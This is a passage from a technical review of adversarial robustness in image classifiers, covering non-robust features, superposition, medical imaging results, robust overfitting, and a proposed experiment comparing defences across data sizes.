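If some attacks use informative features and others do not, the case for suppression depends on the proportion of each. Crawford and colleagues measured this proportion by applying their test to copies of the attacked network. They averaged the outputs of four copies, calculated how far an attack moved that average, and divided the result by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the copies respond to the attacked image as they would to a real member of another class. A score near 0 means that the attack exploited a bug in one network.

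The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its weights change slightly.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| SAM | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

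At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on an ordinary network manipulate features that its copies also use, but at 1/255 most exploit bugs. A defender can remove some of these bugs without giving up any information. SAM raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, while the average perturbation needed to manipulate the network's features stayed at 0.38 in the $\ell_2$ norm, so it removed bugs without making the features less fragile.

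Bugs are also easy to disturb. Crawford and colleagues attacked images at 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The network still gave the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time after an ordinary attack, but only 3.9% of the time after an attack designed to exploit only bugs. In the bug-only case, it returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. When they trained new networks on relabelled images from bug-only attacks, accuracy was close to chance, at 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones.

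The exact shares depend on the threshold. For the adversarially trained network at 8/255, 36.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, but only 9.0% scored below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues think that the two kinds of attack lie on a continuum.

### Features that only one kind of training can use

All these experiments train networks on labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a feature that carries real information should also help networks that learn without labels. They tested three such methods: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activations to measure how much the network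 had learned about the classes.

Li and colleagues used the control set from the filtering experiment, in which each image matches another image's activations in an ordinary network, rather than the relabelled images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary training on this non-robust set gave 64.5% of the accuracy that the original images gave, and a diffusion model gave 14.1%. Images built from robust features gave 88.0% with ordinary training and 86.1% with the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning retained 43.3% of its accuracy with non-robust features and 79.1% with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

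This result is partly unsurprising, because the non-robust patterns are faint and the images that carry them mostly show something else. A network trained to fill in missing patches will mostly learn the visible content, which in this dataset is unrelated to the label. Without labels, the training does little to make the network learn the faint pattern, however well that pattern predicts the class.

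A second test by Li and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. They extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network and added them to random noise, so no visible content could interfere with learning. Contrastive learning on these images gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but ordinary training with labels gave only 18.7%. An attack on the contrastive objective also transferred poorly to classification. It lowered a contrastive network's classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. However, a simplified version of the contrastive attack lowered accuracy to 33.2%, so the separation is not complete.

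A feature that works with only one training method still reduces clean error, but these results make it less likely that non-robust features are properties of the images that any good learner would find. The relabelling results may not apply to a classifier built on a network trained without labels.

### Features packed too tightly

Another explanation accepts that the features are informative but blames the way a network stores them. This is superposition, as in Elimadi's toy model: with more features than dimensions, the directions that stand for them overlap. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction scaled to length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

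$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i^{\top} v_j)$$

The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading shifts by 0.5, even though each feature contributes only 0.005.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that a toy network became easier to attack as it packed in more features per dimension, but they hesitated to say how much this mattered in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis found that, in toy networks, increasing superposition made attacks more damaging and adversarial training reduced superposition. To explain the relabelling result, they argue that attacks work by activating combinations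 of useful features that interfere with one another, so a network trained on attacked images can learn something about the real features.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct, because they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a network's activations into individual features, on several versions of ResNet-18. The activations of the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

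In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) put a narrow layer before the final classifier of an image network. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted attacks' side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary.

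Their toy experiments also cast doubt on transfer as a sign of real features. When the training data forced networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred from one network to another, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement free. An attack that fools all of Crawford and colleagues' copies may therefore exploit a shared arrangement of features rather than a fragile pattern in the images.

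This matters for the choice of defence:

- Suppressing features would help by leaving the rest more room, even if the features removed were not themselves fragile. Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable cost, because superposition lets a small network do the work of a larger one.
- Protecting features through adversarial training appears to reduce crowding already, at least in toy networks.
- Preserving features looks more promising than it did in the linear models. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. When their toy network had a dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

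Nobody has yet shown that extra capacity lets a full-sized image classifier keep its non-robust features safely. Extra capacity cannot help when the attacker reverses the input itself, as the attacker does with the small input in the toy problem.

A third account attributes adversarial examples to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident of a class. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real images of a class varied in roughly 10 to 20. If a class fills nearly all of the space, every image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. On this view, a defence has to stop networks from being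 confident about meaningless images, and sorting useful features into robust and non-robust ones may not be enough. However, the evidence is a correlation, and adversarial training could cause both the lower dimensionality and the greater robustness.

### Medical images under normal and changed conditions

Medical images offer a practical test, because a few points of accuracy matter and conditions differ between hospitals. Mouton and colleagues used five MedMNIST datasets, covering tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. They repeated the random-target experiment with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and the new networks scored well above chance on all five. Class-averaged accuracy was 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They did not run the fixed-target version, so some of this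 accuracy may come from leaked robust features.

They also compared ordinary with adversarial training, as the first section described for the tissue slides. To see how the networks handle test images that differ from the training images, they tested both kinds on MedMNIST-C, which adds noise, blur, contrast changes and other corruptions to the original images. The table shows the two datasets for which they report numbers for the full comparison.

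| Test images | Tissue slides, ordinary | Tissue slides, adversarial | Retinal scans, ordinary | Retinal scans, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 76.1% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| Attacked at 4/255 | about 0% | 57.5% | about 0% | 59.0% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points, except on the chest X-rays, where it did not help. Networks trained only on non-robust features generally fell to just above chance on corrupted images, again except on the chest X-rays. This supports the view that non-robust features are largely responsible for the drop in accuracy on corrupted images.

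The gain may be smaller in practice, because noise and blur resemble the small pixel changes used in adversarial training more than the changes caused by a new scanner or a different group of patients do. Mouton and colleagues also did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might close some of the gap without discouraging any features.

### When the information is worth its risk

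These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that discouraging non-robust features costs $g$ points of accuracy on clean images and gains $h$ points on attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, it pays when the share of attacked images exceeds

$$\frac{g}{g+h}$$

For the tissue slides, $g$ is 12.5 and $h$ is 57.5, so the break-even share is 18%. For the retinal scans it is 15%. Ilyas and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 give a share of 6%, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by only 4.5 points. If the images are corrupted rather than attacked, the shares rise to 37% for the tissue slides and 24% for the retinal scans.

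If all errors count equally, the calculation seems to favour keeping the features, because few systems face attacks on 6% of their inputs, let alone 18%. But attackers choose their targets. In a filter that blocks banned images, the attacked images are the ones the filter exists to catch, and a single successful attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes. One should then weight each error by the harm it does, and even a small share of attacks can justify giving up the features. If attackers can make only very small changes to an image, however, many successful attacks will exploit bugs, and a method such as SAM may be a less demanding first step.

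Attackers who can alter the training data pose another risk. Nakkiran points out that the fixed-target result also works in reverse: an attacker who makes tiny changes to every training image can teach a network to give the wrong class, even with all the labels correct. He calculates from Ilyas and colleagues' figures that such a network would give the attacker's chosen labels on 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Developers who train on images collected from strangers therefore have a reason to discourage non-robust features even if nobody can tamper with the images at test time.

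For a hospital that trains and uses a classifier on images from the same scanner, with no outside access to either, non-robust features are probably worth keeping. Doctors may still object to decisions based on patterns they can't see, and Mouton and colleagues suggest asking them whether they would prefer to keep the features. A manufacturer that sells the same classifier to many hospitals has a weaker case for keeping them, because differences between scanners could reduce accuracy by more than the features add. It should measure that loss on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.

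## Whether the result holds for real images and deep networks

The argument for protecting non-robust features comes mostly from linear classifiers trained on artificial data. Tanner and colleagues also report a small test on photographs in an appendix. The test supports their ranking of defences, but it uses no deep network and does not vary the amount of data. Studies of deep networks have often varied the amount of data, but nearly always with the same kind of training perturbation.

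### A linear classifier on photographs

Researchers can't set the variance of each feature in a photograph, so Tanner and colleagues used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns called components. Across the dataset, the weights are uncorrelated and their variance falls from the first component to the last, so they resemble the many-feature data in the theory.

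One task was to separate cars from trucks (classes 1 and 9 of CIFAR-10) using the first 2,500 components. The other used the first 500 components of FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, to separate the odd-numbered classes, such as trousers and sandals, from the even-numbered ones, such as coats and bags.

Tanner and colleagues first looked for the components that made the classifier vulnerable:

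1. They trained a linear classifier on the components without any perturbation.
2. They gave each component a robustness score, which adds up its contribution to the margin over all the training images and subtracts a term for the attack.
3. They called a component robust if its score was above a cutoff, set at 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for FashionMNIST.
4. They attacked the classifier through all the components, then through the robust or the non-robust ones alone.

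| Components the attacker could change | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 22.25% | 3.97% |
| Robust only | 22.30% | 4.51% |
| Non-robust only | 26.45% | 5.78% |
| All | 26.45% | 6.32% |

On CIFAR-10, attacking the non-robust components alone did as much damage as attacking all components. Attacking the robust ones added 0.05 percentage points, which is one image if the test set was the usual 2,000 images of these two classes. On FashionMNIST, the non-robust components accounted for about three quarters of the boundary error.

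This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoffs by hand so that the non-robust components would explain most of the boundary error. If a cutoff were high enough to label every component non-robust, those components would explain all of the error on any dataset. The appendix does not list how many components fell on each side of the cutoffs.

The comparison of defences is more informative. Tanner and colleagues retrained the classifier adversarially and gave the robust components no protection. They protected the non-robust components either equally, in proportion to their variance, or in inverse proportion to it.

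| Protection of the non-robust components | Adversarial error, CIFAR-10 | Clean error, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 26.45% | 3.97% |
| Proportional to variance | 26.30% | 3.88% |
| Uniform | 23.00% | 3.91% |
| Inverse to variance | 22.70% | 3.91% |

On CIFAR-10, uniform and inverse protection removed most of the damage, while proportional protection hardly helped. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the uniform and inverse defences work well. These two differ by 0.3 percentage points, or six images out of 2,000, which is too little to rank them.

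The weight formula from the theory suggests why proportional protection did badly. It shrinks each weight according to the component's protection divided by its variance. Suppose two non-robust components have variances of 0.1 and 0.01, their average protection is 1, and the constant $c$ is 0.01. The formula then gives these weights:

| Protection | Weight kept, variance 0.1 | Weight kept, variance 0.01 |
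|---|---|---|
| Proportional to variance | 85% | 85% |
| Uniform | 91% | 50% |
| Inverse to variance | 98% | 35% |

Proportional protection treats both components alike, although the second is much easier to attack. The other two defences remove most of the second component's weight.

Another possible explanation is that proportional protection was simply a weaker training attack. This could be the case if the three defence matrices differed in overall size in this test, which the appendix does not specify. The appendix also gives no attack budget or training budget for the images, so the errors are hard to compare with those in the theory.

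### What the image test says about clean error

Every defence raised clean error in the two-block model, but on real images clean error rose little or not at all. Clean error cannot exceed adversarial error, so on CIFAR-10 it was at most 22.70% with inverse protection and 23.00% with uniform protection, compared with 22.25% for the undefended classifier. Any rise was therefore less than one percentage point. On FashionMNIST, clean error fell slightly.

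Overfitting could explain the CIFAR-10 result. The undefended classifier misclassified 7.5% of its training images and 22.25% of new ones, so it had probably put weight on many components because of chance patterns in the training images. Reducing such weights does not lower accuracy on new images, as with the irrelevant input in the two-input example.

With the standard training sets, the sample complexity ratio is about 4 for the CIFAR-10 task (10,000 images and 2,500 components) and 120 for FashionMNIST (60,000 images and 500 components), so FashionMNIST is closer to the abundant-data case. The undefended FashionMNIST classifier overfitted much less, with errors of 3.3% on the training images and 4.0% on new ones, but protection still did not raise clean error. This may be because the non-robust components carry little information about the label in this task, or because the training attack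 was weak.

The two datasets differ in much more than the ratio, so they cannot be treated as two points on a curve. Tanner and colleagues used one data size for each. They also did not test suppression (deleting the non-robust components) or preservation (leaving those components unperturbed while perturbing the rest), so their test compares only ways of protecting.

A two-class task also leaves out some features that matter when there are more classes. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang study features that several classes share and argue that they are typically useful for robust classification. For example, wheels help separate cars and trucks from the other eight classes in CIFAR-10, but are little use for telling a car from a truck.

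### Robust overfitting

In Tanner and colleagues' linear model, training runs until it reaches the minimum of the loss, so the error depends only on where that minimum lies. With a deep network, the error under attack also depends on when training stops.

In an example from Wu and colleagues using TRADES on CIFAR-10, clean error kept falling throughout training, but error on attacked test images began to rise after about 105 passes through the data. This pattern, called robust overfitting, appears across datasets, network designs and kinds of adversarial training, and the usual remedies for overfitting do little to prevent it.

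Several explanations involve non-robust features. Wu and colleagues favour one from earlier research, in which the network becomes robust enough late in training to start memorising non-robust features of the training images. These memorised features do not carry over to new images.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, put more of the blame on the perturbations. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed the training set at pass 100, before overfitting began. The changes affected only the images that the network already handled well under attack, meaning those with an adversarial loss below 1.7:

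- Removing these images altogether greatly reduced robust overfitting.
- Keeping the images but no longer perturbing them left the overfitting severe.

Yu and colleagues infer that the images themselves caused the overfitting. However, training on unperturbed images is ordinary training, which encourages a network to use non-robust features. The second network may have lost robustness for that reason. If so, the two results do not isolate a single cause.

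In a more direct experiment, Yu and colleagues added an extra perturbation to the training images between passes 50 and 100, in the opposite direction to the attack. They did not add it to the test images. The larger the extra perturbation, the worse the network did on attacked test images, and gradually increasing it reproduced the pattern of robust overfitting.

They explain this as a feedback loop. The attack used in training adapts to the network. While the network is weak on an image, the attack mostly interferes with non-robust features. Once the network is strong on that image, the attack has to interfere with robust features to raise the loss. Networks are usually stronger on training images than on new ones, so the perturbations in training stop matching those the network will face on new images. Its features then generalise worse, which further widens the gap between its performance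 on training images and on new ones.

If this is right, protection can change even when the training budget is fixed. The linear model shows a simple version of this effect, because the worst perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its protection times its current weight. As the weight on non-robust features falls, more of the perturbation goes to the robust ones. This shift reaches a balance in the linear model, but in a deep network it may continue until robustness on new images declines.

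Yu and colleagues tested two remedies on the images with low adversarial loss. One varies the strength of the attack on those images, with budgets from 0 to 24/255, and the other trains on altered copies of them (data augmentation). They report that both can reduce robust overfitting and improve robustness.

### When fewer images give a more robust network

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces robust overfitting to a minority of images that are hard for the network to learn. These images may be atypical of their class or mislabelled.

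Their theoretical argument concerns a linear classifier with a logistic output. As before, an image's pull on the weights shrinks as its margin grows, and it also depends on the size of the input. Leaving the size of the input aside, take a hard image with a margin of 1 and an easy one with a margin of 4, and let an attack lower both margins by 0.5:

| | Pull without attack | Pull under attack | Increase |
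|---|---|---|---|
| Hard image, margin 1 | 0.269 | 0.378 | 0.109 |
| Easy image, margin 4 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.011 |

The attack raises the hard image's pull about ten times as much as the easy image's. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attack always widens the difference in pull between hard and easy images, and that a larger attack budget widens it more.

The same pattern appears in deep networks on CIFAR-10. Across networks trained with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, larger budgets greatly increased the average prediction error on the 10,000 hardest training images but barely changed it on the 10,000 easiest.

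When the learning rate dropped at pass 100, the network trained at 8/255 began to fit the hard training images under attack, and its accuracy on attacked test images began to fall rapidly. Its accuracy on the easy training images did not change, so the harm seems to come from memorising the hard ones.

Lee and colleagues then removed hard images from the later part of training. This improved clean accuracy after ordinary training, and it improved accuracy under attack after adversarial training by a larger amount. Since it is difficult to know how many images to remove, they propose keeping all the images and softening their labels. The harder a picture of a cat is, the less certain the network is trained to be that it shows a cat.

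In the linear theory, every new example comes from the same distribution and follows the same labelling rule, apart from random noise, so more examples improve the estimate of each weight. In CIFAR-10, however, the last few thousand images can make a network less robust. A comparison of defences at different data sizes would have to keep the share of hard images constant, or a change in the mix of images could look like an effect of the number of images.

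### Gains from extra and generated images

Extra data can help adversarial training despite robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues remark that enlarging the training set does not easily cure robust overfitting, but Lee and colleagues note that extra data improve generalisation more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Both can be true, because a larger dataset can raise the best accuracy a network reaches without stopping accuracy from declining later in training.

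Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra images do not need human labels. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 more photographs, and then adversarially trained a new network on both sets of images. They also proved that unlabelled examples can close the gap between robust and ordinary learning in Schmidt and colleagues' two-cloud model.

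Later researchers replaced collected photographs with generated ones. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to produce up to 50 million images in the style of CIFAR-10. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues also used generated images to train the network that tops RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The table splits the error of the three networks under the standard AutoAttack suite at that budget.

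| Network | Extra training images | Clean error | Boundary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 10.3% | 30.2% | 40.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 6.8% | 22.6% | 29.3% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Generated | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

Both parts of the error fell together, and boundary error stayed at about three quarters of the total, whereas in Tanner and colleagues' two-block model its share grows with more data. The networks also became larger and the generated images improved, so the table does not isolate the effect of data.

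Bartoldson and colleagues tried to separate these influences with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. They used the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones to predict accuracy under attack. They found that earlier record-holding models had used more computation than their accuracy required. By balancing these factors better, they beat the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less when classifying images.

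The formulas that predict the plateau near 90% also suggest that scaling alone is an impractical way to get far beyond the current record. Tanner and colleagues' theory also predicts a plateau above zero error. The resemblance proves little, because the height of the plateau in the theory depends on the defence, and Bartoldson and colleagues did not compare defences that target different features.

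The other results in the table don't separate protection from suppression or preservation either. All three networks trained against perturbations that could change each pixel by up to the same amount, which corresponds roughly to the uniform defence in the linear theory. (With an $\ell_2$ budget, the correspondence would be exact for principal components, because switching from pixels to components only rotates the space, which leaves an $\ell_2$ ball unchanged.) Adding data under this defence shows how well uniform protection scales, but finding out whether another defence would scale better requires training the alternatives on the same data.

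### Changing the direction without changing the data

A few methods for deep networks treat some directions or layers differently, although they were not designed to study the amount of data. Two of them, SIP-AT and its opposite, PART, weaken the training attack in different regions of the image. Others act on the trained network.

The method in *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) is probably the closest deep-network counterpart to suppression in the linear theory. It projects a trained network's internal features onto their most robust directions, which it finds from the eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix (their principal components). This discards the other directions, so an attack can no longer work through them, and it adds no computation at test time. The paper derives which directions are most robust for a simplified class of models and tests the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100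 and two versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

MeanSparse, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues introduced in 2024, also suppresses part of the signal after adversarial training. When an activation differs only slightly from its average, the method replaces it with the average. This reduces the effect that small changes from an attack have on later layers. On ImageNet, at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 62.12%.

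The CIFAR-10 version of MeanSparse comes closest to testing suppression with very large amounts of data, because it starts from Bartoldson and colleagues' network. But its lead over that network under AutoAttack disappeared under a different attack, so the apparent gain may only reflect a poor search by AutoAttack. Even a gain that held under other attacks would show the benefit of adding suppression to uniform protection, not of replacing uniform protection with suppression.

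*Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2024) is closer to protection. CLAT identifies the layers that mainly learn non-robust features and adversarially fine-tunes only those, updating the selection as the layers change during training. Adjusting fewer parameters is meant to reduce overfitting. A success for CLAT would not confirm the linear result, because CLAT directs the training updates at certain layers, whereas the defence matrix directs the perturbation at certain features.

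Li and Li tracked robust and non-robust learning in deep networks during training, but they also used a uniform perturbation. No published study of deep networks appears to vary both the direction of protection and the amount of training data.

### An experiment that would separate the strategies

Such a study is feasible with existing methods. It could use the principal components of the images as its features, as Tanner and colleagues did. These components are the same for every network, so the defences can be compared. The study should use a fixed rule on held-out images to determine which components count as non-robust.

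Each component $i$ has a protection $\Delta_i$, which sets how far the training attack can perturb it. The perturbation in that component is $\delta_i=\sqrt{\Delta_i}\,u_i$, and projected gradient descent runs on $u$ inside an ordinary $\ell_2$ ball. The attack never perturbs a component with zero protection, and it can perturb one component twice as far as another if the first has four times the protection.

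Each network would have the same design and differ only in its defence:

| Arm | Treatment of non-robust components | Treatment of robust components |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Unperturbed | Unperturbed |
| Uniform protection | Perturbed | Perturbed equally |
| Protection aimed at non-robust components | Perturbed more as variance falls | Perturbed less |
| Protection aimed at robust components | Perturbed less | Perturbed more as variance rises |
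| Preservation | Unperturbed | Perturbed |
| Suppression | Deleted in training and at test time | Unperturbed |
| Suppression with protection | Deleted in training and at test time | Perturbed |
| Random control | Protection values shuffled among all components | Same |

The random control would show whether the direction matters or only the overall strength of the attack, which the SIP-AT results left open. Each adversarially trained arm should also have its training budget tuned on validation images, separately for each data size and test budget. Otherwise the benefit of a stronger uniform attack could be mistaken for the benefit of a better choice of direction, as it can in the two-block model.

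For CIFAR-10, reasonable sizes would be 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million training images. A single generator should produce all of them, because otherwise the smaller sets would consist of photographs and the larger ones of generated images. With 3,072 pixel values per image, the sample complexity ratio would range from 1.6 to about 1,600. Even the largest set may not be "abundant" for a deep network, since a ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights.

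An image generator might fail to reproduce faint patterns that predict the label in real photographs, and these patterns are the features under study. Repeating the experiment on 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would check for this. Every run should take the same number of training steps, and the researchers should record both the final network and the one that does best on validation images. Otherwise, robust overfitting could determine the ranking.

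In every arm, the attacker must be free to change the whole image at test time. The attacks should include AutoAttack at several $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets and an attack adapted to each defence. For suppression, the adapted attack has to compute gradients through the step that deletes components. Further attacks limited to the robust or non-robust components would show how much each network still relies on those components.

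The main measure would be adversarial error, reported with its clean and boundary parts. The most informative result would be how the gap between two arms changes with the amount of data. If photographs behave like data with one type of feature, the gap between uniform protection and ordinary training should eventually shrink by a factor of about ten or more for each tenfold increase in data. If they behave like data with several types, the gaps between defences should level off. The linear theory also predicts that protection will beat suppression at small attack budgets, and that well-tuned versions of both will do about equally well at large budgets in the two-block case.

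Some of these gaps would be hard to detect. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If one network withstands the attack and the other doesn't on 10% of those images, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is about 0.3 points. In the two-block example with $c = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.2, the gap between uniform protection and suppression was 0.8 points, which such a test could probably detect. The gap between uniform protection and extra protection for the non-robust block was only 0.1 points, which would take roughly 400,000 test images to detect, even before allowing for random differences between training runs.
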